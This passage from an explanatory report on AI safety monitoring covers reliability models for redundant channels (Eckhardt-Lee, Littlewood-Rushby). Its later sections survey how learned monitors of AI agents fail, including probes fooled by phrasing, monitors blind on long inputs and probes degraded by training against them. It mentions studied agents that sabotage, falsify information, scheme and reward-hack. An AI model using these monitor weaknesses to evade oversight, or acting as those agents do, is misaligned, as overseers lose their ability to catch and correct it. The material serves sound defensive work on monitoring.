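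If we choose a program and an input at random, the program fails with probability E[θ], the average difficulty. Now suppose that we choose two programs separately and run both on the same input. For a given *x*, both fail with probability θ(*x*)². Averaging over the inputs gives:

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The first term is the probability that both programs would fail if their failures were independent. The second is the variance of the difficulty, which is never negative and is zero only if practically every input is equally hard. Separate development makes the choice of one program independent of the choice of the other, but it doesn't make their failures independent. When one program fails, the input is probably hard, so the other is more likely to fail too.

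A small share of hard inputs can have a large effect. In this example, the two channels fail independently of each other on any given input:

| Inputs | Share of inputs | Each channel fails | Both fail | Contribution to the joint rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 99% | 0.0001 | 0.00000001 | About 0.01 in a million |
| Hard | 1% | 0.1 | 0.01 | 100 in a million |

Overall, each channel fails on 0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.1, or about 0.0011, of the inputs. Multiplying 0.0011 by itself gives about 1.2 joint failures in a million. The true rate is about 100 in a million, roughly 83 times higher, and almost all of these failures occur on the hard inputs.

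If one channel is an agent and the other its monitor, about 91% of the agent's failures occur on hard inputs, where the monitor misses one in ten. The monitor therefore misses about 9% of the agent's failures. Someone who tested it on ordinary inputs would find it wrong on only 0.11% of them and, assuming independence, would expect it to miss only about 0.1% of the agent's failures.

Adding more channels also helps less than it would if failures were independent. Eckhardt and Lee considered a population of programs that fail on average on 2 inputs in 10,000. If the programs failed independently, a majority vote among five of them would bring the failure probability below one in a billion. With the variation in difficulty across inputs that Eckhardt and Lee assumed, it would take 17 programs. They had no data on the actual variation, so the figures only illustrate the size of the effect.

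Voting can make a system less reliable. On an input where 60% of programs fail, a majority vote of three programs is wrong about 65% of the time, and larger groups do worse. If such inputs cause most of the failures, a single program is more reliable than a vote.

The model describes the average over all programs that might have been written. Two particular programs may fail on entirely different inputs, and so fail together less often than independent programs would. But a company can't assume it has such a pair just because separate teams wrote them.

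### Diversity that changes which inputs are hard

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to channels that developers build by different methods. Each method has its own difficulty function, θ_A for channel A and θ_B for channel B. The joint failure probability becomes:

P(both fail) = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

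The covariance is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods, and negative if inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. When it is negative, the channels fail together less often than independent channels would. Littlewood and Miller show that this is possible in theory, and that using diverse methods reduces the probability of joint failure.

In the example above, suppose each channel still has trouble with 1% of inputs, but a different 1%. Both channels are as reliable as before, yet the joint failure rate falls from 100 in a million to about 0.2, a sixth of the figure for independence. If half of the hard inputs coincide, the joint rate is about 50 in a million. If only a tenth coincide, it is still about 10, or eight times the figure for independence. Diversity has to remove nearly all of the overlap before multiplying the failure rates gives a safe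 estimate.

Differences between channels therefore matter only if they change which inputs are hard. The coding agents came from different companies and wrote in different languages, but many made the same mistake about circles. Nuclear engineers often make one channel depend on temperature and another on pressure or flow, so a situation that is hard for one channel may be easy for the other. A server monitor that reads live traffic differs from the agent in a similar way, because an outdated inventory doesn't make its task harder.

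The formula is hard to use because the covariance is rarely known. Measuring it generally requires a record of joint failures, and a system safe enough to use will have produced few or none.

### The Sizewell B reactor and the "possibly perfect" channel

Littlewood and Rushby found a way to avoid the covariance when one channel is very simple. In the early 1990s, one of them had helped assess the protection system of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, and their work grew out of that assessment. The reactor has two protection systems, and either can shut it down.

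The primary system has about 100,000 lines of software, partly because it also tests its own hardware and manages its spare parts. Nobody thought it plausible to claim that so much software was free of faults. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini report in *Modelling software design diversity* (2001) that the system was originally required to fail on no more than one demand in 10,000, where a demand is an occasion when the reactor needs to shut down. A later study found that one in 1,000 would still give a tolerable risk, and the regulator accepted that figure.

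The secondary system is hard-wired, does much less and doesn't depend on software. It is simple enough that engineers might claim it has no design faults. Littlewood and Rushby call such a channel "possibly perfect". A perfect channel never violates its critical safety properties, however long it runs. Their definition leaves out failures of physical components, which engineers understand better. A regulator is unlikely to accept that perfection is certain, but might accept a probability of, say, 99%.

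Let A be the complex channel and B the simple one. Let *p*_A be the probability that A fails on a randomly chosen demand, and *p*_B the probability that B is imperfect. The argument has three steps:

1. The system fails on a demand only if both A and B fail.
2. B can fail only if it is imperfect. The probability that both fail is therefore no greater than the probability that A fails and B is imperfect.
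3. Whether B is imperfect gives no information about whether A will fail on this particular demand. The two probabilities can therefore be multiplied:

P(system fails) ≤ *p*_A × *p*_B

Step 3 would not work if it used B's failure instead of B's imperfection. If B fails on a demand, that demand is probably hard, so A is more likely to fail on it too. But B's imperfection is a permanent flaw in its design, so knowing about it doesn't make any particular demand more likely to be hard.

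An imperfect B may well fail on the same demands as A. The bound allows for this, because step 2 in effect treats an imperfect B as failing every time A does. This avoids the covariance, but it also means the bound ignores any demands on which A fails and an imperfect B would succeed.

If A fails on one demand in 1,000 and B has a 1% probability of being imperfect, the system fails on at most one demand in 100,000. If B were instead an ordinary channel that failed on 1% of demands, nobody could justify that figure without evidence about how the two channels' failures overlap.

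Engineers need different evidence for the two probabilities. They can estimate *p*_A by running A on demands chosen as they would arise in real use, which is feasible down to about one failure in 10,000 demands. For *p*_B, they need a design simple enough to analyse completely, preferably with a mechanically checked proof that it satisfies its safety properties. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that values of *p*_B between one in 100 and one in 10,000 are credible, but acknowledge that nobody had experience assessing such probabilities. If B fails even once in final testing, engineers can no longer claim it is perfect and must replace the whole channel.

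Long operation without failure can also support the claim. According to Littlewood and Rushby, work by Littlewood and Povyakalo shows that the longer software runs without failing, the more an assessor should attribute this to the software being perfect rather than to a very small failure rate. An assessor who ruled out perfection from the start could not draw this conclusion.

### Doubts that affect both channels

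The three steps treat *p*_A and *p*_B as known numbers, but assessors have only beliefs about them, and those beliefs may be connected. Suppose assessors see A fail in a test and suspect that its developers misunderstood the safety requirements. If B's developers worked from the same requirements, the assessors should also become less confident that B is perfect. Multiplying their average estimates of the two probabilities would then give too low a figure.

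Littlewood and Rushby deal with this by setting aside a probability *C* that some shared flaw exists, and assuming that the system will certainly fail if it does. The bound becomes:

P(system fails) ≤ *C* + *p*_A × *p*_B

They suggest 0.00001 for *C*, borrowing a limit that British nuclear assessors place on claims about common-cause failures. With *p*_A at 0.001 and *p*_B at 0.01, the bound is 0.00002. Half of that comes from *C*, so better channels could at most halve the bound.

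Littlewood and Povyakalo later developed an alternative that does not require *C*. Littlewood and Rushby quote its rule as "multiply the claims and add the doubts". For example, if assessors are 95% confident that *p*_A is below 0.0001 and 90% confident that *p*_B is below 0.0001, their doubts add up to 15%. They can therefore be at least 85% confident that the system's failure probability is below 0.0001 × 0.0001, or one in 100 million.

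The rule works however closely the assessors' beliefs are connected, because the combined claim can be false only if at least one of the separate claims is false, and the probability of that is at most 5% + 10% = 15%. If the combined claim is false, the rule puts no limit on the failure probability, and the system could be very unreliable. The rule alone therefore can't give a useful figure for the overall probability of an accident.

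### The formulas for a monitor

Littlewood and Rushby then adapt the argument to a monitor. A monitored system usually runs continuously instead of waiting for demands, so they replace A's failure probability with a failure rate, *f*. Over a short period *t*, the system fails with probability about *f* × *t*, and the monitor can miss the failure only if it is imperfect. If *q*₁ is the probability of such an imperfection, the rate of missed failures is at most *f* × *q*₁.

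The two channels may also share sensors or other mechanisms. Let *m*₁ be the rate of missed failures from these shared causes, and leave those failures out of *f*. Then:

missed-failure rate ≤ *m*₁ + *f* × *q*₁

False alarms come from the monitor or from something it shares with the system. Let *q*₂ be the probability that the monitor is imperfect with respect to false alarms, *a* the rate at which it raises them if it is imperfect, and *m*₂ the rate from shared causes:

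false-alarm rate ≤ *m*₂ + *a* × *q*₂

If a missed failure costs *c*₁ and a false alarm costs *c*₂, the total risk per hour is:

risk ≤ *c*₁ × (*m*₁ + *f* × *q*₁) + *c*₂ × (*m*₂ + *a* × *q*₂)

Suppose that a system fails once in 10,000 hours on average, and its monitor has a 1 in 1,000 probability of being imperfect. Multiplying the two gives one missed failure in 10 million hours. But if a shared sensor also causes one missed failure in a million hours, the total rises to about one in 900,000 hours, and the sensor accounts for 91% of it.

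Reducing the monitor's probability of imperfection tenfold, perhaps through a laborious proof, would lower the rate of missed failures by only about 8%, while halving the shared term would lower it by about 45%. For this system, a separate sensor for the monitor is probably a better use of effort than a better proof.

False alarms can cancel a monitor's benefit. Suppose each missed failure costs $1 million. Without a monitor, the risk is about $101 an hour, and with one it falls to $1.10. Now suppose there is a 1% chance that the monitor is imperfect, that an imperfect monitor would raise one false alarm every 100 hours, and that shared causes add nothing. The false-alarm rate is then at most 0.0001 an hour. If a false alarm costs $100 of an engineer's time, it adds one cent an hour to the risk. If it triggers an automatic response that does $1 million of damage, it adds $100 an hour, and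 the company is no better off than without the monitor.

Littlewood and Rushby are more optimistic about monitors than about paired protection channels. They argue that a simple check of a safety property differs so much from a complex working system that assessors can treat their beliefs about the two as independent. They therefore leave out *C* and keep only the terms for shared mechanisms, which engineers can reduce by good design. This is reasonable if different people derive the monitor's properties directly from the hazards, but less convincing if the same misunderstanding could affect both channels. On the Airbus A340 that ran short of fuel in its engine tanks, one mistaken idea of what counted as a healthy computer affected both the fuel computers and the logic that suppressed the warning.

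The argument from perfection also does not cover the choice of what to monitor, which was the problem on Flight 903. How well a measurement indicates failure varies from one situation to another, so Littlewood and Rushby treat it as a question of reliability.

### Why the bound gives no credit to learned monitors

A monitor that relies on a trained classifier or a language model nearly always has a known error rate. If tests show that it misses some failures, it is certainly imperfect, so *q*₁ is 1 and the bound becomes *m*₁ + *f*, the failure rate of the system without any monitor. Lowering the error rate does not improve the bound unless the rate reaches zero and engineers have good reason to believe that it will stay zero.

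The bound describes the worst case, in which the monitor misjudges every change that the agent mishandles. Even for a monitor that is right 99.9% of the time, the two channels' error rates alone can't rule this out. A real learned monitor will usually do better, but its developers have to show by how much.

A fixed rule can still justify a lower estimated rate for the failures it covers. Suppose the server agent fails 0.0001 times an hour, and a fifth of its failures break a simple rule, such as a ban on changes outside working hours. A rule-checking monitor with a probability of imperfection of 0.001 would make missed failures of that kind extremely rare. The other four-fifths would still occur at a rate of 0.00008 an hour. To reduce those, the company would probably need a learned monitor, for which the bound is not useful.

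For a learned monitor, the company has to measure how often the monitor misses the agent's actual failures:

missed-failure rate = *f* × P(monitor raises no alarm, given that the agent fails)

The last term is one minus the monitor's coverage. If the monitor misses 10% of the agent's failures, the missed-failure rate is 0.00001 an hour, a tenth of the rate with no monitor. The company can't estimate this term from the monitor's error rate on ordinary inputs. In the earlier example, that error rate was 0.11%, but the monitor missed 9% of the agent's failures.

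Measuring a monitor's coverage requires a large, representative sample of failures. If a monitor catches all of 100 representative failures, the company can be about 95% confident that it misses fewer than 3% of them in general. An agent that fails once in 10,000 hours would take a million hours of operation to produce 100 failures. The company could run many copies of the agent or provoke failures artificially, but provoked failures may be easier to recognise than real ones. A new version of the agent may fail in different ways, so the company would have to measure the monitor's coverage again.

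## How learned classifiers work and fail as monitors

A learned monitor converts the evidence it receives into a score and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Developers train it on examples instead of writing the scoring rule themselves, so its mistakes depend heavily on which examples they use.

### Four kinds of learned monitor

A detector of unfamiliar input needs no examples of failure. It measures how far each new input lies from the monitored model's training data. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, describe a common version for image classifiers, which uses the Mahalanobis distance. The developers run the training images through the network and record each image's features, the numbers in the last layer before the output. They calculate the average features μ_c for each class *c*, such as cars or trucks,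 and a matrix Σ that describes how much the features normally vary. For a new image with features *z*, the score is the distance to the nearest class:

*D*(*z*) = min over *c* of (*z* − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*z* − μ_c)

The matrix gives more weight to a deviation in a feature that varies little. If one feature has a standard deviation of 1 and another, unrelated feature has a standard deviation of 10, a deviation of 5 adds 25 to the score for the first and 0.25 for the second. The monitor raises an alarm when *D* exceeds the threshold, which researchers often set so that 95% of familiar images pass.

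A monitor can also learn to predict when the monitored model will perform badly. Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components*, built one for a network that reads German speed-limit signs. Their method has seven steps:

1. List the conditions likely to cause errors and write transformations that imitate them. They chose haze and blur. The haze transformation replaces each pixel *x* with (1 − ε)*x* + ε*C*, where *C* is the colour of the haze and ε is its strength.
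2. Apply every combination of strengths to a set of clear images. Five levels of haze and five of blur turned 4,110 images into 25 sets, or 102,750 images.
3. Measure the monitored model's accuracy on each set.
4. Label each set by that accuracy. At 70% or more the car may drive normally, between 40% and 70% it must limit its speed, and below 40% it must stop or hand over to a person.
5. Divide the labelled images into training and test data.
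6. Train another network to predict the label from the image alone.
7. Test it on images held back from training.

On the road, this monitor receives the same image as the sign reader and outputs one of the three levels, so the thresholds of 70% and 40% are built into its labels. It gave the right level for 92% of the test images. That figure is probably too high, because Vardal and colleagues shuffled the images before dividing them, which put differently degraded copies of the same photograph in both the training and test data. A monitor that always chose "normal" would have scored about 60%.

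The labels describe conditions, not individual mistakes. In a set on which the sign reader is 75% accurate, every image is labeled "normal", including the quarter that it misreads. A monitor trained this way can signal when a car should slow down, but it can't identify which sign the reader has misread.

A probe works on the monitored model's activations. In the version that Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, uses to detect harmful requests, the developer takes the activations at one layer for the last eight tokens of a request (a token is a word or part of one) and averages them. For the model Llama 3.1 8B, this gives a vector *x* of 4,096 numbers. After rescaling each number to a common range, training on labelled requests finds a weight for each one and an offset *b*. The score is:

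*s* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*₄₀₉₆*x*₄₀₉₆ + *b*

The logistic function, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), turns this score into a number between 0 and 1. A score of 0 becomes 0.5 and a score of 2 becomes about 0.88. The probe raises an alarm when the result exceeds the threshold. It needs very little extra compute to run, because the monitored model computes the activations anyway. A few hundred labelled examples are enough to train the probe.

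The remaining kind is a language model that reads an agent's transcript. In *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (2026), the monitor is a prompted language model that receives the user's requests, the tool calls and their results, but not the agent's reasoning. It writes an analysis, then gives a suspicion score from 1 to 10. Scoring worked much better than a yes-or-no verdict when the monitor could raise only a few false alarms. If the monitor refuses to answer or gives no valid score, the system records a 5. With a threshold above 5, these failures would not raise an alarm, so operators should count missing scores separately.

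### Choosing the threshold

Developers commonly set the monitor's alarm threshold so that a fixed share of the harmless examples in a labelled set would trigger it. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) used 5% for both a probe and a language model. That rate may suit an experiment, but a company whose agents produce 10,000 mostly harmless transcripts a day would get about 500 false alarms daily, over five times as many as the two reviewers in the earlier example could handle.

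Reducing a monitor's false alarms can make it miss most of the bad cases it would otherwise catch. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested a probe for detecting agents that falsify information. The probe's AUROC was 0.979, where AUROC is the probability that a monitor scores a randomly chosen bad case higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. At a threshold that flagged 2% of neutral turns, the probe caught 56.8% of the transcripts with falsification. At 1%, it caught only 18.9%. AUROC summarises performance over all thresholds, including many that produce far too many alarms to be useful.

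A developer can instead choose the threshold by weighting each kind of error. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) does this for probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. It gives a weight of 50 to the false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic, 5 to the rate of missed attacks, and 2 to the false-alarm rate on harmless questions about security. A rise of one percentage point in false alarms on ordinary traffic therefore cancels out a fall of ten points in missed attacks. These weights make sense for a product with many innocent users. An observe-only monitor on a server agent could use a more sensitive threshold, since a false alarm there takes an engineer a few minutes to check.

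### Detecting the wrong thing

*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) measured how poorly unfamiliar input predicts a model's errors. In one example, brightening a set of photographs reduced a network's accuracy from 93.7% to 80.4%. A detector that flagged every brightened photograph as unfamiliar would raise about four false alarms for each error it caught.

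They then simulated a perfect detector of unfamiliar input, which was possible because they knew which images were unfamiliar, and measured how many of the network's errors it would catch. They ran 54 tests, using three collections of familiar images, nine unfamiliar sets for each collection, and two types of network. In some tests, the unfamiliar images showed kinds of object that the network had no label for, so every answer about them was wrong. Even in those tests, the perfect detector typically missed more than 7% of the network's errors, because the network also made mistakes on familiar images. The detector missed a larger share when the unfamiliar images were altered versions of familiar ones.

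Guérin and colleagues also compared six real monitors. The ranking depended on whether they counted unfamiliar images caught or model errors caught, so a company that relied on the first measure could choose the wrong monitor. They propose scoring monitors against the model's wrong answers, which are easy to identify with labelled test data.

Later work has taken this criticism in two directions. Li and colleagues argue that detectors built on a classifier's features or confidence are unreliable even at recognising unfamiliar input. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, a group that includes Guérin, keep such detectors but give them a narrower role beside other monitors. They tested three monitors on a network that locates the runway in simulated images from a landing aircraft:

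- A fixed rule checked whether the aircraft's position and angles were within the range for which the engineers had designed the system.
- An image check raised an alarm if the brightness, colour saturation, amount of detail or number of edges was outside its usual range.
- A feature monitor raised an alarm if the network's internal features fell outside the range seen in its correct detections.

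The network was wrong on 20.2% of 2,212 images. Together, the monitors caught 48% of these errors, which Dario and colleagues take as evidence that the monitors complement one another. But they also rejected 39% of the images the network got right. Rejecting the same number of images at random would have caught about 41% of the errors, so the combination was only slightly better than chance. The feature monitor caught the most errors relative to the number of images it flagged, catching 20% of the errors while flagging 10.6% of the images. The other two each flagged about a fifth of the images and caught roughly a fifth of the errors.

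Probes can detect the wrong thing too. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to separate harmful requests from harmless ones. The probes were over 98% accurate on held-back requests from the collections used for training, but recognised between 0% and 43% of harmful requests from two other collections. A classifier that only counted words and short phrases did nearly as well as the probes on the original collections.

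The probes had learned to detect the phrasing of requests more than their harmfulness. Wang and colleagues replaced the harmful content of the requests but kept the sentence structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still classed 63% to 92% of these harmless requests as malicious, but classed most of them correctly when the researchers rephrased them.

Better-chosen training data helps. Tsatsos trained probes on XSTest, a set of requests in which the harmless ones deliberately contain alarming words, for example when a programmer asks how to kill a Python process (a running program). These probes beat a text-only classifier by 0.15 to 0.20 in AUROC. On requests from other collections, the lead was 0.03 to 0.20, and the probes flagged 29% to 42% of requests that sounded harmful but weren't. Any developer of a probe can make the same comparison to check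 whether reading the activations adds anything, which it doesn't if counting words works as well.

### Losing accuracy when inputs change

Kramár and colleagues measured how well monitors for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash worked on requests unlike their training data. The probes were trained mainly on short requests. The researchers tested them on prompts averaging more than 900,000 tokens that contained a short harmful request among large amounts of ordinary code, and on conversations that became harmful only after several turns. The table gives some of the results.

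| Monitor | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe, short training prompts | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, long training prompts added | 9.4% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 1.2% |
| Probe using the highest-scoring token | 15.3% | 0.4% | 30.5% | 7.8% |
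| Probe using the highest-scoring window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 11.4% | 55.4% | 27.4% | 0.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 0.7% |

The linear probe failed on long prompts because it averages its scores over every token. Suppose each token of a harmful request scores 10 and each ordinary token scores −1. If 100 harmful tokens appear among 100 ordinary ones, the average is 4.5. If they appear among 900,000 ordinary ones, the average is almost exactly −1, nearly the same as it would be without the harmful request.

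Taking the highest score instead of the average fixes this, but a long prompt also gives harmless text more chances to score high by accident, so the probe that relied on single tokens raised false alarms on 7.8% of long harmless prompts. Kramár and colleagues preferred a compromise that averages scores over windows of ten tokens and takes the highest average. An attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token, did about as well once its training data included long prompts, but training then took 22 times the resources.

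No remedy worked in every case, and even the preferred probe missed about a quarter of the multi-turn attacks, although its training data included synthetic examples of them. Adversarial inputs can also mislead every kind of learned monitor. Google has since deployed probes of this family in Gemini, and the models in the table are no longer its newest, so the exact error rates are out of date.

More recent monitors can still fail on long inputs, though. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) tested language models as monitors of agent sessions from 2 to 64 turns long. Two of the seven monitors were nearly perfect on short sessions but barely better than chance on long ones, and nothing in their short-session results predicted this. A company whose agents work for hours should therefore test its monitor on transcripts of that length.

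### Confident mistakes

Li and colleagues tested monitors that raise an alarm when the monitored model has low confidence in its answer. They monitored 14 image classifiers and set the alarm threshold so that 95% of familiar images passed. On average, more than 60% of unfamiliar images also passed, because the classifiers were confident about them.

These mistakes follow from how a classifier works. A network trained only on cars and trucks has to divide its confidence between those two labels. If a dog shares the features that distinguish trucks from cars, the network can label it a truck with near certainty. Adding a label for "anything else" helps only if the training examples for that label resemble what arrives later. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". The network then correctly labelled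 bottles and cans as "anything else", but failed to do so for hamsters and mice.

Calibration corrects scores that are too high or too low overall. Suppose a monitor gives a score of 0.9 to 200 cases, and only 60 of them are real failures. Calibration replaces 0.9 with 0.3, which helps an engineer decide which alarms to read first. However, standard calibration methods don't change the order of the scores. If a real failure scored lower than most harmless cases, it still will after calibration. The correction also holds only while new cases resemble those used for calibration. Scores still need to be checked against outcomes when a language model is instructed to treat its score as a probability, as in the monitor prompt in *PreAct-Bench* (2026).

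A monitor can also abstain when its score is inconclusive. In a cascade, a cheap monitor handles the clear cases and passes the rest to a better, more expensive one. Kramár and colleagues set two thresholds on a probe's score. The probe raised no alarm below the lower threshold and raised one above the upper threshold, and Gemini 2.5 Flash decided the cases in between. When the probe sent 8% of requests to Flash, the cascade made fewer weighted errors than either monitor alone. At another setting, it did better than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. The margins of error were wide, so the saving in cost is more certain than the gain in accuracy.

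In a cascade, the high-compute monitor can't correct a low-compute monitor that is confidently wrong, because it never receives the case. If the probe gives a long attack a very low score, the cascade misses the attack even if Flash would have caught it. Sending a random sample of the low-scoring cases to the high-compute monitor would show how often this happens. This is easy to do with an observe-only monitor, because nothing has to wait for the answer.

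### Too few real failures

The better a model is, the fewer failures its monitor can learn from. One network that Guérin and colleagues studied misclassified only 127 of its 50,000 training images. Detectors of unfamiliar input avoid this shortage by learning only what normal data look like, but their developers usually count all the training data as normal, including the examples that the model gets wrong. Removing these examples takes almost no effort, and when Guérin and colleagues did so before fitting one detector, the average share of errors it caught rose slightly, from 75% to 77%, with almost no loss of precision.

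Developers who need examples of failure often make them artificially, as Vardal and colleagues did by adding haze and blur to images. A monitor trained on such examples may not recognise failures that its developers didn't think to imitate. The haze Vardal and colleagues added, for example, was uniform across each image, while real fog thickens with distance.

Artificial examples are a particular problem for deception monitors. A common method is to tell a model to answer some questions honestly and others dishonestly, then train a probe on the difference. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) found that such probes did poorly across varied test sets because the sets contained many different kinds of deception. It recommends probes aimed at particular kinds, but each extra probe adds false alarms. Ten probes that each independently flag 1% of harmless cases would together flag almost 10%.

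Probes can still do well with enough suitable data. *Telling FIBS* (2026) trained probes to detect falsehoods on as many as 152,980 examples and tested them on agents that committed sabotage. With false alarms held to 1%, the best probe for each agent flagged more of the steps after the sabotage began than a monitor based on the language model Kimi K3 did. It also did better than asking the agent's own model. The probes were far less accurate on the smallest model in each family, so a good result on a large model doesn't carry over to a smaller one.

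### Inherited blind spots

A monitor that reads the monitored model's features or activations can use only what the model has learned to represent. Li and colleagues trained a network on images of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, and tested whether the Mahalanobis distance could identify dogs as unfamiliar. The AUROC was 0.537, barely better than chance. The network had not been trained to tell dogs from cats, so its features for the two overlapped heavily. A better distance formula can't recover a difference that the features don't contain. Larger networks trained on more varied data have fewer such gaps, but even the largest one tested had them.

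Dario and colleagues found a similar weakness when they added heavy noise to the runway images. The network was wrong on 81.6% of the noisy images, and the feature monitor caught only about 6% of these errors. The noise disrupted the same features that the monitor relied on. The image check, which doesn't use the network, caught every error.

It did so by rejecting every image, which was reasonable in that much noise. In thick simulated fog, the same check was far too strict. The network still read 71% of the images correctly, but the check rejected 94% of those. The fixed rule about the aircraft's position could not help in either case, because noise and fog don't change the position. Each check suits a particular kind of problem, so a company has to know which problems it expects before choosing among the checks.

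Adding a simple rule to a learned monitor helps most when the rule uses evidence that the monitored model did not produce. For example, if an outdated inventory misleads an agent that manages servers, a probe for harmful intent will probably miss the mistake because the agent has no such intent. A rule that checks the agent's target list against live traffic would still catch it. Two learned monitors that rely on the same model or evidence are a weaker combination.

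### Going stale when the model changes

In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) tested how well probes keep working when the monitored model changes. Duan trained probes for four purposes on two fairly small models, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 2.5 7B, left the probes unchanged, and measured their AUROC again after various updates to the models. The tests covered 2,520 combinations of model, probe and update.

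Quantisation, which stores a model's weights less precisely to reduce the computing resources it needs, did little harm to the probes. About 2% of them lost 0.05 or more in AUROC, and none fell below 0.70, the level at which Duan considered a probe unusable. Fine-tuning, which trains the model further for a particular purpose, did much more harm. Depending on the method, 43% to 54% of the probes lost at least 0.05, and about 14% became unusable. The losses were largest for probes for personal information and smallest for those that separated unsafe requests from safe ones resembling them.

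Tsatsos found, more reassuringly, that probes trained on four base models worked about as well on later models built from them, including versions trained to reason at length. On XSTest, AUROC changed by between −0.011 and +0.027, even though the direction in the activations that separates safe from unsafe requests had turned by 17 to 35 degrees. The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because Duan's most stable probes also used XSTest. However, *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) found that fine-tuning Qwen 2.5 7B on only 256 examples of refusals reduced the performance of XSTest probes by 8.1 points.

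When a probe goes stale, the information it needs often survives in a different form. Duan ran the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new versions of each model and fitted a map from the new activations to the old ones. In a smaller set of tests, this repaired all 111 stale probes. The standard was lenient, counting a probe as repaired if it recovered half of its lost AUROC, but the probes for personal information returned almost to their original level. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) found a similar result in models that were still training. Probes fell nearly to chance within 1,500 further training steps, and a fitted map restored them in all nine cases.

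A stale probe continues to produce scores, so it gives no sign that it has stopped working. Duan therefore recommends retesting every probe after any fine-tuning and making quick checks after quantisation. The threshold also needs rechecking, since an update can shift all the scores and change the false-alarm rate. These checks are harder for a company that rents its model, because the provider may update it without notice. Language models that read transcripts don't depend on activations, but their thresholds can also go stale if the agent starts writing or acting differently.

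The damage is worse when developers use a probe's score to train the monitored model. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) describes a probe for harmful answers whose AUROC fell to 0.30 after 400 such training updates, so it tended to score harmful answers below safe ones. New probes fitted to the same model reached 0.83 to 0.87, which shows that the model still represented harmfulness, but in a way the original probe could no longer detect. Developers who train a model with a probe should therefore keep a different one for monitoring and refit it after training.

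## Several AI monitors that share models or evidence

When either of two monitors can raise an alarm, and each misses 10% of an AI agent's failures, both would miss the same failure only 1% of the time if they failed independently. Knight and Leveson found that separately written programs do not fail independently, and recent studies have found the same of language models. How much a second or third AI monitor helps therefore depends on whether it shares a base model or evidence with the others.

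### How often language models make the same mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the wrong answers of 349 models on 12,032 multiple-choice questions from the public leaderboard of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and of 71 models on 14,042 questions from Helm, a Stanford benchmark. When both models in a pair got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer an average of 60% of the time on Helm, where guessing among the wrong answers would give 33%, and 42% on the Hugging Face questions, where guessing would give 13%. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

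Comparing models' shared mistakes with random guessing sets a low bar, because some wrong answers appeal to almost everyone. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, often because it was attractive. But shared mistakes do harm whatever their cause. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the legal questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of them, but a majority vote ignores a lone correct answer. A company with observe-only monitors can act on a lone correct warning by paging its engineer whenever any monitor flags a problem, though it then gets every monitor's false alarms.

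Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity in a way that allows for accuracy, since two accurate models agree often simply by being right. Their score is:

κ = (*c*_obs − *c*_exp) / (1 − *c*_exp)

Here *c*_obs is how often the two models agree, calculated from the probabilities they give to each option, and *c*_exp is how often two independent models of the same accuracy would agree. Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. Independent models would both be right on 64% of questions and choose the same wrong answer on about 1.3%, so *c*_exp is 65.3%. If the two models agree on 80% of questions, κ is about 0.42.

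Goel and colleagues had nine models grade the answers of 39 others without an answer key. Graders gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and marks. Part of the correlation exists because accurate models resemble accurate graders, but 0.35 to 0.65 remained after controlling for accuracy. For example, one Qwen model judged a smaller Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a Llama model 67%, although the Llama model scored 51% on the multiple-choice version and the smaller Qwen model 41%. Across 130 models, more capable models made more similar mistakes. A monitor that resembles the agent it watches will therefore probably be too lenient about the agent's mistakes.

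Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked how many independent votes a panel is worth. Nine models from seven families judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. If *k* is the number of judges and φ the average correlation between their errors, the number of effective votes is:

*n* = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × φ)

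With nine judges and a φ of 0.391, *n* is about 2.2. It can't exceed 1/0.391, or about 2.6, however many judges with that correlation a company adds. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. When all nine agreed, they were wrong on 9.1% of items, compared with about 0.02% if they had judged independently. Using only the best judge from each family didn't help, and asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike.

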